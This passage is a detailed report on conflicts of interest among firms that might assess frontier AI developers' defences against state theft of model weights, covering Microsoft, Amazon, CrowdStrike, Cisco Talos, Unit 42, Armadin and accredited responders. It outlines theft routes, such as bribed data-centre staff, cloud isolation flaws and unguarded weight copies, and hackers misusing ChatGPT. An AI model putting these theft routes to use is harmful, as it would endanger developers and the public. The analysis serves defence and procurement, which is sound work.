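Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI's competitors. In November 2025, it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported that Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake in the quarter to June 2026. Microsoft also has a smaller interest in the French developer Mistral.

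Microsoft also builds its own models. The October 2025 agreement freed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. In June 2026 its AI division released seven models, called MAI, for tasks such as coding, image editing and speech, according to 陆. Chief executive Satya Nadella has said the company is speeding up this work.

Microsoft could therefore gain something from a harsh finding about OpenAI. Some customers might switch to Claude, which Microsoft also sells, or to MAI. OpenAI might also have less leverage when the two companies next revise their agreement. But Microsoft's stake of around $310 billion and the $10 billion of revenue a quarter are probably worth far more to it than those gains, so on financial grounds alone it should prefer OpenAI to look secure.

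Microsoft's interest in a finding about Anthropic is harder to work out. Microsoft would lose some money on its Anthropic shares and cloud contract if Anthropic looked insecure, but Anthropic's customers might move to OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a much larger stake. Google, Meta and SpaceX compete with Microsoft and with companies it part-owns, so a harsh Microsoft report on any of the three would need the same caution as a harsh Mandiant report on OpenAI.

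### When the weights are on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI matters more because Microsoft is also partly responsible for protecting OpenAI's weights, and so can't assess the company as an outsider. On Azure, as on other clouds, the provider and the customer divide this work. Microsoft guards the buildings, maintains the hardware and network, runs the software that keeps customers apart, and supervises the employees who administer all of this. OpenAI decides which of its own staff can log in, what programs they run and where they put copies of a model.

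A state trying to steal OpenAI's model weights could attack either side of that division. It could steal an OpenAI engineer's login, or it could target Microsoft by bribing a data-centre technician or exploiting an unknown flaw in the software that separates customers. If the weights are stolen through Azure, OpenAI may have made no security mistakes and may not have the records that would show the theft.

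Microsoft's licence creates another route to OpenAI's weights. According to the October 2025 announcement, Microsoft keeps rights to model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its own products, so it presumably has copies that its own employees manage. RAND's warning about forgotten copies applies here, because a thief could use a copy stolen from either company. OpenAI could get a good rating from an assessment that covered only the systems it controls, even if Microsoft kept the same weights on less secure servers.

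If Microsoft's investigators did the assessment, they would spend much of it judging their own employer, as Mandiant would if it examined Google's cloud for Anthropic. They might also be judging their own work, since Microsoft reported that its threat-intelligence experts directly support the company's security. They might also find it hard to imagine an attack that their colleagues had not already considered.

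Microsoft's report could criticise OpenAI's passwords, laptops and hiring severely while going easy on Azure. A careless OpenAI engineer is OpenAI's problem, but a flaw in the software that separates Azure's customers would worry every company on Azure and might cost Microsoft a great deal to fix. An insurer who did not know where the model weights were stored would see a report that criticised only OpenAI as tough and independent. To catch this, the insurer could list every place that holds a copy of the weights and check whether the report covers the provider's staff and systems at each one.

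Microsoft, like Google with Gemini, has a strong reason to want to know privately whether a model has been stolen. A theft would lower the value of its shares in OpenAI, and its licence would be worth less if a foreign company could offer the same model cheaply. Microsoft's engineers are probably the best witnesses on how Azure works, but an outside firm should draw the conclusions.

Even an outside firm would need Microsoft's cooperation. Cloud providers seldom let a customer's consultants inspect their buildings or test shared systems. They usually provide a compliance certificate instead, which does not show whether the systems could withstand state attackers. OpenAI would have to persuade Microsoft to release logs, answer questions about its administrators and permit some testing. If Microsoft refused, the assessor could only report that part of the defence as unexamined.

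The April 2026 terms let OpenAI use other clouds for all its products. This gives it more bargaining power when it asks Microsoft for access, which may make checking easier. But each additional cloud adds buildings and administrators to check. It also gives another large company a hosting tie to OpenAI, and the companies that run the biggest clouds employ many of the people who know most about state hackers.

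### The joint report on state hackers who used ChatGPT

Microsoft and OpenAI have investigated state hackers together. On 14 February 2024 they announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five state groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian group, which works for military intelligence, had asked about satellite communications and radar. The Iranian group had drafted deceptive emails and looked for ways to hide malicious code. The North Korean group had searched for experts on its country's weapons programs, presumably to target them. The Chinese groups had mostly translated documents, fixed code and done research.

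OpenAI could see what its users typed but had little experience of identifying spies, while Microsoft had followed these groups for years and knew their habits and infrastructure. Combining what they knew helped them identify the accounts, which neither would have found easy alone. For someone assessing OpenAI, this is an advantage of Microsoft over an ordinary consultancy, which could not have contributed the same evidence.

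The conclusion also suited both Microsoft and OpenAI. They reported that the hackers had gained little from the models beyond what ordinary tools already offered, and that Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used them. A finding that ChatGPT made state hackers much more dangerous would have hurt both companies' sales. Outsiders could not check the conclusion, because the companies published short summaries rather than the hackers' conversations.

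The finding was probably right at the time. In January 2025, Google reached a similar conclusion about hackers' use of Gemini, although Google also sells AI and had the same reason to prefer that conclusion. The companies also deserve some credit for announcing that foreign intelligence services had been using their product. But the investigation covered what hackers did with OpenAI's models, not whether they could steal one.

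DART's account of a break-in it investigated in July 2025 is a more direct example of how Microsoft writes about OpenAI. The intruders hid their instructions to infected machines inside traffic to an OpenAI service for programmers, where few defenders would look. Microsoft published the details that November, named OpenAI in the title, and said that the attackers had misused a normal feature and that the service had no flaw. That seems fair on the published facts. OpenAI shut down the attackers' account. The case shows that Microsoft will publish a mildly awkward finding about OpenAI, but nobody knows what it would do with a seriously damaging one.

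### The suspected copying by people linked to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best. On 28 January Bloomberg reported that, the previous autumn, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft told OpenAI, and the two companies investigated. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from building competing models this way.

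The suspects in this case stole no weights, but apparently paid for access and saved the answers. The service ran on Azure, and Microsoft's researchers reportedly spotted the activity and raised the alarm. An assessor without access to Azure's records would have had to rely on OpenAI to notice it. Large, unusual data transfers are also among the few signs that a theft of weights might leave, so Microsoft's ability to see them is relevant to detecting espionage.

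Microsoft and OpenAI both had a commercial interest in the story. American technology shares had just fallen sharply because DeepSeek's success made investors wonder whether developers needed to spend so much on computing power. A suggestion that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI made that success look less impressive. The information came from unnamed people, and neither company published the evidence.

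Microsoft's researchers had reportedly raised the suspicion months before R1 appeared, which makes it less likely that the company invented it for commercial reasons. On 29 January, the day after Bloomberg's story, Microsoft began offering R1 to Azure customers. It was apparently willing to sell a model whose makers it suspected of copying from its partner. A client should not assume that Microsoft will always take OpenAI's side, or that it will act on its researchers' suspicions when ignoring them is profitable.

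### Amazon's investigators

Amazon is less famous than Microsoft for investigating spies, but its cloud, the world's largest, gives it a lot of evidence. Its threat-intelligence team runs MadPot, a network of decoy servers that look like easy targets and record what attackers do to them. Amazon reported in 2023 that MadPot had captured code from Volt Typhoon that helped identify the group's other activity. In August 2025 Amazon disrupted an operation by Midnight Blizzard, the group that had broken into Microsoft. The hackers had planted code on legitimate websites and were trying to trick visitors into giving them access to Microsoft accounts.

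Amazon also has a team that helps customers respond to break-ins, and has sold this help as a subscription since December 2024. The team works mainly on customers' Amazon cloud accounts. It can help less with bribed employees, office networks or other companies' clouds, so a client is less likely to consider Amazon for a complete assessment of a developer. More often, Amazon will be the host whose cooperation the assessor needs.

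### Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is slightly larger than Google's. A filing made just before Anthropic set its share price in November 2026 put Amazon's stake at 14.7%, though the final percentage is probably a little lower. At the price that valued Google's stake at $147 billion, Amazon's would be worth about $160 billion. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2024, then added $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more. Like Google's shares, the preferred stock that Amazon reported holding in April had no voting rights, according to Nolan.

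Amazon's stake in Anthropic has sharply increased its reported profits. Amazon reportedly made $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. That figure included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its normal business, mainly from Anthropic. If a damaging security report reduced Anthropic's value, Amazon's shareholders would see the effect in the next quarterly results. A similar loss on OpenAI is less likely to be visible in Microsoft's results because of how Microsoft accounts for its stake.

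Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud and chips over ten years, as Nolan reported in June, and Amazon sells Claude to its customers. An assessment of Anthropic would therefore have to cover Amazon's data centres, just as an assessment of OpenAI has to cover Azure.

Amazon also became a large investor in OpenAI in 2026, announcing a $50 billion investment in February. The investor site Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* relayed a *Financial Times* report of 31 July that Amazon had paid the full amount and held roughly 5%. OpenAI already had a $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud, and index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that OpenAI expanded it by $100 billion over eight years. The stake and contract figures come from secondary accounts, so a client should check them against Amazon's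 latest quarterly filing.

Amazon also competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, since it trains its own models. But its shares in them and contracts with them are worth so much that it would probably prefer both to look secure. If customers left Anthropic for OpenAI after a bad report, Amazon would recover part of its loss, though its stake in OpenAI is much smaller. Amazon's clearest reason to be harsh is that a complete review of OpenAI would include Microsoft's Azure, the main competitor of Amazon's own cloud. Microsoft would be unlikely to let Amazon's employees inspect it.

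## Checking firms with no cloud owner: CrowdStrike, Unit 42, Talos and Armadin

Some well-known investigators of state hackers have no parent that runs a large cloud or trains frontier models. CrowdStrike is an independent listed company. Unit 42 is part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Talos is part of the network-equipment maker Cisco, and venture investors back Armadin. All four still have ties to frontier developers, partly because security firms now want to use the developers' models in their own work.

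### CrowdStrike's coalition with OpenAI

CrowdStrike became widely known in 2016 for blaming two Russian groups for a break-in at the Democratic National Committee. Its main product, Falcon, watches customers' computers and reports suspicious activity, which gives the company's investigators recent evidence from many networks. CrowdStrike also responds to break-ins, and worked on this year's incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A client who had ruled out Mandiant and Microsoft would probably call CrowdStrike next.

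On 23 April 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) launched Project QuiltWorks, a coalition that helps companies find and fix software flaws before attackers find them with AI. It named OpenAI as a member, alongside Accenture, EY, IBM and Kroll. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic search a customer's code for flaws, CrowdStrike's specialists rank the flaws by what an attacker could reach, and the consultancies help with repairs. The customer's board gets a summary. CrowdStrike sells its part as a renewable 12-month subscription.

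The coalition grew quickly. On 5 May CrowdStrike added Armadin, KPMG and six other firms, and on 28 May it added five companies from the cyber-insurance business, including Liberty Mutual and Marsh. Amazon Web Services joined in June, and by the end of August the project was also using Nvidia's open Nemotron models, according to CrowdStrike. On 10 September CrowdStrike named ten more partners in the United States and Canada. These announcements add up to at least 29 members besides CrowdStrike.

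This makes a second opinion harder to find. A client who hired CrowdStrike and then asked EY or KPMG to check the work would be asking a CrowdStrike business partner. An insurer in the coalition would have a similar problem if it relied on CrowdStrike's judgement to price coverage for OpenAI.

### Early access to restricted models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given CrowdStrike access to models that most companies could not get. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure important software. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the project but did not publish each partner's share.

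OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks defenders' identities before giving them models designed for security work. CrowdStrike announced on 16 April, in *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026), that OpenAI had selected it for the program. CrowdStrike has since said that its work with the two developers' restricted models produced more than 2,400 software-flaw findings.

This access may give a developer more influence over CrowdStrike than any fee would. If Anthropic dropped CrowdStrike after a harsh report, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco could keep using the newest model while CrowdStrike could not. Anthropic could do this by leaving CrowdStrike off the list for the next release, without publicly canceling a contract. Neither developer is known to have made such a threat, but an assessor might still worry about it.

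### The deals of September 2026

CrowdStrike announced two more deals, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic, at its annual conference on 2 September. In the OpenAI deal, it agreed to monitor Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on customers' systems and block actions the customer has not allowed. It also began using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber in the assessment service it had launched with QuiltWorks. In the Anthropic deal, it put Falcon on the Claude Marketplace, where customers can pay for it with part of the money they have already committed to spend with Anthropic. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* reported that the two announcements came five hours apart. CrowdStrike did not publish the value of either deal.

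The OpenAI deal creates a confidentiality problem separate from bias. The service uses GPT-5.6 Cyber to work out how an attacker could move through a network. If a client ordered it for Anthropic without changes, CrowdStrike might feed details of Anthropic's weaknesses into a model made by Anthropic's main competitor. This is avoidable because CrowdStrike's software can use several companies' models, but the contract should specify which models may process the evidence and where they run.

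Anthropic also seems to be a CrowdStrike customer, since CrowdStrike gave it one of five customer awards at the same conference. If Anthropic uses Falcon on its own computers, CrowdStrike's consultants would have to judge how well their employer's product protects Anthropic and whether it creates a new risk. Falcon has deep access to the machines it monitors, and in July 2024 a faulty Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A state that got control of Falcon's updates could use them to enter customers' networks, much as intruders used SolarWinds updates in 2020. The consultants may well be reluctant to put that risk in a report.

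Constantin reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, that Anthropic had also recruited CrowdStrike to help protect power and water systems.

None of these announcements mentions CrowdStrike buying shares in either developer, or the reverse. This is weak evidence that no ownership tie exists, because a press release about products might not mention a small investment. CrowdStrike has a venture fund, so a client should ask for a written statement covering the fund and senior staff.

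### How much CrowdStrike depends on the developers

CrowdStrike's revenue was $1.58 billion in the quarter to 31 October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Its subscriptions were bringing in $6.26 billion a year. If Anthropic paid CrowdStrike $60 million a year, a very large security contract, that would be about 1% of its subscription revenue. Microsoft depends on OpenAI for roughly ten times that share.

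CrowdStrike could also replace some of what a developer supplies. On 1 September it introduced SafeMind, its own family of security models, which it built with Nvidia and advertised as cheaper and more protective than a general frontier model. If SafeMind performs as advertised, CrowdStrike could lose one developer's models without much damage to its products. It would have more trouble replacing a sales channel or access to the next restricted model.

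CrowdStrike also has commercial ties to the cloud companies that host the AI developers. Since February 2026, customers have been able to buy Falcon on Microsoft's marketplace and count the purchase towards their Azure spending commitments, according to CrowdStrike and Microsoft. In April, Google Cloud named CrowdStrike its security partner of the year for the second time running. If an assessment covered these clouds, CrowdStrike would be judging companies that help sell its products.

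CrowdStrike announced on 23 November that it had agreed to buy Zscaler, whose service checks traffic between a company's employees and the internet or the company's own systems. The purchase would add more ties, because any frontier developer that uses Zscaler's service would become a customer of the combined company. A declaration of interests from this autumn may therefore soon be incomplete.

CrowdStrike also has a reason to be harsh, because it sells remedies for the problems its assessors find. When it expanded QuiltWorks in May, it advertised that one of EY's large customers had found nearly 45 million vulnerabilities within hours. A number like that may frighten a board into buying software, but it is little help in judging whether a state could steal model weights. The greater danger is probably that a report would have hundreds of pages on flaws Falcon can detect and only a few paragraphs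 on bribed employees.

### Palo Alto Networks and Google Cloud

Palo Alto Networks makes firewalls and other security products. Its Unit 42 has researchers who track state groups and consultants who respond to break-ins, so it can offer much the same mix of skills as CrowdStrike.

Palo Alto Networks' largest known tie is to Google. On 19 December 2025 the company and Google Cloud announced a multibillion-dollar agreement under which Palo Alto Networks would move important internal systems to Google's cloud. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, put the value at close to $10 billion over several years, but the companies did not confirm that figure. Spread over five years, the payments would average about $2 billion a year, compared with Palo Alto Networks' revenue of $9.2 billion in the year to July 2025.

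Palo Alto Networks pays Google under this agreement, so Google can't punish a critical report by cancelling an order. A customer is usually freer to criticise a supplier than the reverse. But Palo Alto Networks would find it hard to leave Google, because it runs products on Google's cloud, uses Gemini in some of them and sells through Google's marketplace. Moving all of that elsewhere could take years.

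Palo Alto Networks would also have an awkward stake in any finding about Google's data centres. If Unit 42 reported that a state could break into them, Palo Alto Networks' customers would ask about their own data. That stake would affect a review of Anthropic, which uses those data centres, as well as one of Google DeepMind. But Google's Mandiant competes with Unit 42, so a poor result for Google might bring Palo Alto Networks some business.

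The Google deal matters less for OpenAI, because Unit 42 could have another firm examine whatever OpenAI runs on Google's cloud. A client would still need to ask whether OpenAI buys Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, because if it does, Unit 42 would be judging its own company's products.

### Cisco's investments in AI developers

Talos is Cisco's threat-intelligence team and also responds to break-ins. In 2018 it exposed VPNFilter, malware that had infected about 500,000 home and small-office routers. The US government linked the malware to Russian military intelligence. Cisco's equipment carries a large share of the world's corporate network traffic, so Talos knows attacks on networks especially well.

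Talos has an ownership tie to Anthropic through its parent company, Cisco. When Anthropic announced its $3.5 billion funding round in March 2025, it named Cisco Investments, Cisco's venture arm, among the investors.

Anthropic did not publish Cisco's share of that round. Cisco had announced a $1 billion fund for AI start-ups in 2024, so its first purchase was probably no more than a few hundred million dollars. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion after the March 2025 round and about $1.1 trillion at its listing in November 2026. If Cisco kept its shares, each $100 million it invested would probably now be worth more than $1 billion, even after dilution from Anthropic's later share sales. Cisco's latest quarterly filing may show a gain, though companies often report such investments as one total.

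A billion dollars is a small sum for Cisco, which had revenue of more than $56 billion in the year to July 2025. If a harsh Talos report cut Anthropic's value by 5%, Cisco would lose about $50 million on each $1 billion it held, while Amazon's holding would fall by about $8 billion. Talos's managers may not know how large Cisco's stake is, and it would be better to keep them from finding out.

Cisco has connections to Anthropic's competitors too. In January 2026 xAI named it as a strategic investor. SpaceX bought xAI the following month, so Cisco may now hold SpaceX shares. Cisco also joined OpenAI's project to build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025. These interests partly offset one another when customers move between developers, but Cisco would lose on all of them if a report made the whole industry look unsafe.

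Cisco's equipment may be a bigger problem for Talos than its shares. A developer that uses Cisco's switches or firewalls depends on them to keep intruders away from the weights, so Talos would have to consider flaws in those products that Cisco has not yet fixed. Talos has published bad news about Cisco's products before. In April 2024 it gave a detailed account of how a state group had used two previously unknown flaws in Cisco firewalls to spy on governments, though Cisco could hardly have stayed silent, because several governments' cyber agencies issued warnings at the same time.

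### Armadin and its investors

Kevin Mandia's new company, Armadin, builds AI agents that attack a customer's network to find its weak points. SecurityWeek's *Kevin Mandia’s Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding* describes a team of human red-teamers and AI engineers whose software is meant to attack as fast as a real intruder. Such an agent can test far more machines than a human team can, and can do so every day. But it can't bribe a technician as a human intruder might, and Armadin is too new to have years of case files like Mandiant's.

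Armadin has a commercial tie to OpenAI and Anthropic through QuiltWorks, which it joined in May 2026. Its attacking software works with Falcon, and CrowdStrike's staff and partners use the results to decide what to fix. The companies have not published what Armadin earns from this.

Armadin's investors create a different kind of tie. Cooley's *Armadin Secures $189.9 Million in Seed and Series A* (2026), a notice from Armadin's lawyers on 10 March, lists the venture firm Accel as the leader of the round. Google Ventures, Kleiner Perkins, Menlo Ventures and In-Q-Tel also took part, as did two earlier backers. In-Q-Tel invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, which might reassure an American client but worry a foreign one.

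Menlo Ventures is also a large investor in Anthropic. It took part in the same March 2025 round as Cisco, and in 2024 it set up a $100 million fund with Anthropic for start-ups that use Anthropic's technology. Accel reportedly invested in Anthropic in February 2026. Armadin therefore shares at least two investors with Anthropic. Alphabet, the parent of the AI developer Google, also holds part of Armadin through Google Ventures, which it funds.

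A shared investor usually matters less than a parent company. Google can replace Mandiant's managers, set their budget and decide what they sell. Menlo cannot do these things at Armadin with an ordinary minority holding. It would not normally have a reason to see a client's draft report, and asking for one would be a serious risk. Armadin's other investors would also lose money if the firm lost its reputation, so they might object to a favour for Anthropic.

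An investor in both companies could still gain financially from a mild report on Anthropic, even if it badly damaged Armadin, because Anthropic is worth so much more. At the November offer price, a 1% stake in Anthropic was worth about $11 billion, nearly 60 times everything Armadin had raised by March. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 1%, an investor with that stake would lose $110 million.

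Whether the investor can act on that depends on its rights. A seat on Armadin's board would let it question managers about important clients. A veto over new funding would give it more influence, because managers of a young company that spends more than it earns know they will soon need money again. Venture firms also introduce start-ups to other companies they have backed, and an investor could stop doing so. A client should therefore ask who sits on Armadin's board, who can block its next sale of shares and how many months it can operate without new money.

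Large index-fund managers such as Vanguard can be ignored as shared investors, because they own part of nearly every big listed company, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Microsoft. A rule that excluded every assessor with a shared investor would exclude all the listed firms without making anyone more independent. Investors matter more if they have a board seat, special rights or a much larger stake in the developer than in the assessor.

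### Consultancies that sell the developers' models

Large consultancies also respond to security breaches, and many have begun to install frontier models for their clients. Their ties to the developers of these models are easy to miss because their security consultants often aren't involved in the deals.

Accenture has one of the largest arrangements. In December 2025 it agreed to set up a business group for Anthropic and train about 30,000 employees to use Claude, and it announced a partnership with OpenAI the same month. In May 2024 PwC became the first company to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large businesses, and it is now in Anthropic's programme for power and water. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would offer Claude to its roughly 470,000 employees.

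These firms earn money when their clients build on a developer's models. If Accenture's security team reported that a state could steal Claude's weights, other Accenture clients might ask why its consultants had recommended Claude. Accenture could lose projects even if Anthropic did nothing. But it had revenue of about $70 billion in the year to August 2025, and it can install another company's model if clients lose confidence in Claude.

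IBM agreed in October 2025 to put Claude into some of its software, but it also trains its own Granite models and runs its own cloud. Anthropic is therefore both a partner and a competitor of IBM, which owns the X-Force response team. IBM's models are not at the frontier, so it probably competes with Anthropic much less than Google does with OpenAI.

EY has audited Alphabet, Amazon and Meta for many years. US rules limit the other work an auditor may do for a company it audits and prohibit some close business relationships between them, so EY might have to decline a security job for one of these companies or accept a narrower one. The rules protect the financial audit and don't establish that EY would give an independent view of whether Gemini's weights are safe.

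In 2023, KPMG committed $2 billion over five years to Microsoft's cloud and AI services, which matters mainly for a review of OpenAI or Microsoft. Kroll has no comparable deal on the public record, but it earns part of its revenue by selling and running CrowdStrike's products, and CrowdStrike gave it two partner awards in September. A client that hires Kroll to avoid CrowdStrike might not get the independence it wants.

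### How strong the ties are

A tie can be measured by the size of a contract, by control, and by what the assessor would lose if the developer stopped working with it. The table applies these measures to the main cases, with Microsoft for comparison.

| Firm and developer | Share of the firm's revenue | Control | What the firm would lose if the developer left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 11% in the quarter to September 2026 | Microsoft controls its own investigators and owns about 25% of OpenAI | Its largest AI customer and much of the value of its shares |
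| CrowdStrike and Anthropic | Unpublished; $60 million a year would be about 1% | No shareholding announced | An award-winning customer, early models and a sales channel |
| CrowdStrike and OpenAI | Unpublished | No shareholding announced | Early models and a coalition member |
| Palo Alto Networks and Google | Palo Alto Networks pays Google, reportedly close to $10 billion over several years | No controlling stake either way | A cloud that is hard to replace, and marketplace sales |
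| Cisco and Anthropic | Unpublished | Cisco controls Talos, but bought only a minority stake in Anthropic | Early models; its shares would remain |
| Armadin and Anthropic | Unpublished | Shared investors may have board seats or vetoes | Little directly, unless investors withheld new money |
| Accenture and Anthropic | Unpublished, probably small | No controlling stake either way | Fees for installing Claude |

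All of these ties look weaker than Microsoft's to OpenAI or Google's to Mandiant. They also vary by developer. For Google DeepMind, Talos or CrowdStrike would probably be easier to defend than Unit 42. For OpenAI, Unit 42 may well be easier to defend than the other two, since its largest known tie is to an OpenAI competitor. CrowdStrike looks like an awkward choice for Anthropic because it would be assessing a company that is both its customer and its supplier, and probably assessing its own software too.

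A small firm can look more dependent on a developer than a large one when dependence is measured by share of revenue. A single $2 million assessment for OpenAI would bring in a tenth of the revenue of a specialist that earns $20 million a year, which is close to Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. CrowdStrike could lose the same contract with little effect on its revenue. A client who wants a small firm with no outside ties should therefore pay enough in advance that the firm can afford to lose the developer's future business.

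## Counting the incident-response firms that remain independent

No public register lists the firms that can investigate state hackers and have no stake in a frontier developer. But agencies in Britain, Germany, France and the United States have tested firms for this ability, and removing those with ties to frontier developers from the agencies' lists gives a rough count of 30. Only about a third of these have clearly published their own work on state groups, and perhaps four firms could lead an assessment of a frontier developer.

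### The official lists

The lists mostly use the term advanced persistent threat (APT), which usually means a skilled, patient group working for a government.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recognises incident responders at two levels. NCSC's *Assured Cyber Incident Response Scheme* (2024) requires firms at the higher one, the Enhanced Level, to show that they can track advanced persistent threats (APTs), deal with their intrusions and identify the likely culprit by a sound method. Their analysts must use the firm's own data as well as other people's reports. NCSC defines an APT by its stealth and persistence and does not mention governments. However, *NCSC CIR Standard Level*, a page from CREST, the industry body that helps run the scheme, describes Enhanced firms as able to handle state-backed attackers.

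Public announcements identify seven firms that have held the top level at some time. *IT security companies certified* (Rowe) named the first five: Detica (part of BAE Systems), Context, Mandiant, MWR and Dell SecureWorks. NCC Group held it by August 2023, and Palo Alto Networks' *Raising the Bar for Incident Response* (2025) announced that Unit 42 had joined them in September 2025. A client should check any name against NCSC's supplier search, because companies' announcements can be vague. CrowdStrike, for example, advertises that it meets the "CIR Standard" but does not claim the Enhanced Level.

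Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has a longer list and probably an easier test. A firm sends in documents about its services, then spends several hours explaining to BSI's experts how it would handle fictional attacks. BSI's *Qualifizierte APT-Response Dienstleister* (2020) named 12 firms in March 2020. At least 15 more have joined since, going by company announcements and the trade press:

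- 2021 and 2022: Bechtle, CrowdStrike and Northwave
- 2023: BlackBerry, Airbus Protect and Oneconsult
- 2024 to April 2026: Code Blue, CANCOM and Controlware
- No clear date: Cisco Talos, NVISO, aDvens, SECUINFRA, Sophos and Trend Micro

France has the most practical test. According to *What is PRIS qualification?*, a guide by LSTI, which certifies responders, a candidate had to meet 213 requirements and then carry out a trial job in real conditions. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has since revised the rules, most recently in *Prestataires de réponse aux incidents de sécurité* (2025). ANSSI's June 2025 catalogue has a section for the firms that passed.

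The US National Security Agency (NSA) used to accredit incident responders, assessing them in 21 areas such as analysing incidents and collecting network traffic. ExecutiveBiz's *NSA Accredits 7 Companies for Cyber Incident Response Services* named the first seven: Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, FireEye, Mandiant, Maddrix and Verizon. The total later reached 16, and ExecutiveBiz named Sylint, Northrop Grumman, PwC and Symantec among them. NSA's *National Security Cyber Assistance Program (NSCAP)* now announces a "temporary hold" on accreditation. NSA is turning away new applicants, so a recently founded American firm cannot be accredited.

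### Striking out the firms with ties

The British list has seven entries, the German list 27 and the American list 11, for a total of 45. These entries cover firms that were listed at some time, so some may since have lost their place or closed. The count omits five of the NSA's 16 firms and firms that only France has qualified, which probably include Orange Cyberdefense and Thales.

| Step | What changes | Firms left |
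|---|---|---|
| Entries on the three lists | | 45 |
| Remove repeats | Mandiant and FireEye take up four entries, CrowdStrike two | 41 |
| Combine merged firms | Secureworks joins Sophos; Context and Symantec's security services join Accenture | 39 |
| Strike ownership ties | Mandiant (Google) and Talos (Cisco, an investor in Anthropic) | 37 |
| Strike hosting ties | None | 37 |
| Strike large commercial ties | Accenture, CrowdStrike, KPMG, PwC and Unit 42 | 32 |

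The hosting step removes no firms because an earlier step already removed Mandiant, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon is among the 45 entries. The last step removes five firms that have a large commercial tie to a developer. A tie counts as large if the firm resells or installs a developer's models, runs a joint business with a developer, or has a contract worth billions with one.

The 32 survivors are a mixed group:

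- **Makers of security products:** Arctic Wolf (which bought BlackBerry's security business), G DATA Advanced Analytics, Sophos, Trend Micro and the successors of MWR
- **Consultancies and specialist responders:** aDvens, BFK, Code Blue, Corporate Trust, DCSO, ERNW Research, HiSolutions, Maddrix, NCC Group, Northwave, NVISO, Oneconsult, QuoSec, SECUINFRA, Sylint and SySS
- **Parts of larger groups:** Airbus Protect, BAE Systems, Bechtle, Booz Allen Hamilton, CANCOM, Controlware, Grant Thornton's German firm, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Telekom Security and Verizon

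Some of these firms still have smaller ties. Deutsche Telekom, which owns Telekom Security, announced a partnership with OpenAI in December 2025. Bechtle and CANCOM sell Microsoft's products. Lockheed Martin co-owns a rocket company that competes with SpaceX. A client would have to decide whether any of these ties matter for the developer under review.

### Which survivors have investigated states

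A place on one of these lists is weak evidence that a firm could judge OpenAI's defences. A firm could pass BSI's interview without ever having found a foreign intelligence service in a client's network. In BSI's 2020 comparison, two of the 12 firms relied on an outside partner for large malware analyses, and only four had ISO 27001 certification for information security. All 12 had a tick for headquarters in the European Union, including FireEye, which was Californian, so the list is also an unreliable guide to nationality.

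A stricter test is whether the firm or its parent has published original technical work on a state hacking group. At least nine of the 32 pass this test. Volexity and Dragos also pass, but neither is among the 45 entries. This is partly because British recognition requires a UK registered office and UK-based staff, according to CREST, and because the American programme is closed. The lists therefore probably omit small American specialists, which may be the most practical choice for a developer in San Francisco.

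| Firm | Example of its work on state hackers | Main drawback for this job |
|---|---|---|
| NCC Group with Fox-IT (UK and Netherlands) | A Chinese group that got past two-factor logins, 2019 | Its owner may change |
| BAE Systems (UK) | With PwC, a Chinese group that reached companies through their IT suppliers, 2017 | Close to the British government |
| Sophos with Secureworks (UK, American owner) | Five years of Chinese attacks on Sophos firewalls, 2024 | Sells products the developer may use |
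| Volexity (US) | Chinese break-ins through Ivanti's remote-access devices, 2024 | Small |
| Dragos (US) | Volt Typhoon's stay of about 300 days in a Massachusetts utility, 2025 | Specialises in industrial equipment |
| Trend Micro (Japan) | Chinese spying on telecoms companies and governments, 2024 | Mainly a product company |
| Arctic Wolf (US) | Chinese spying on European diplomats, 2025 | Mostly monitors ordinary businesses |
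| WithSecure (Finland), a successor of MWR | A back door linked to Russian military intelligence, 2024 | Sold its main consulting business in 2025 |
| NVISO (Belgium) | Windows versions of a Chinese spying tool, 2025 | Works mainly in Europe |
| DCSO (Germany) | A back door linked to North Korea in Russian consular software, 2024 | Works mainly in Germany |
| G DATA (Germany) | The Russian spying program Uroburos, 2014 | Old, and the parent company's laboratory did it |

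Judging firms by their published work favours those that seek publicity. Booz Allen and Lockheed Martin, for instance, have dealt with state hackers for many years but say little about individual cases. A client could ask such a firm for a confidential account of its past work and for referees who can confirm it.

### Four firms that might lead an assessment

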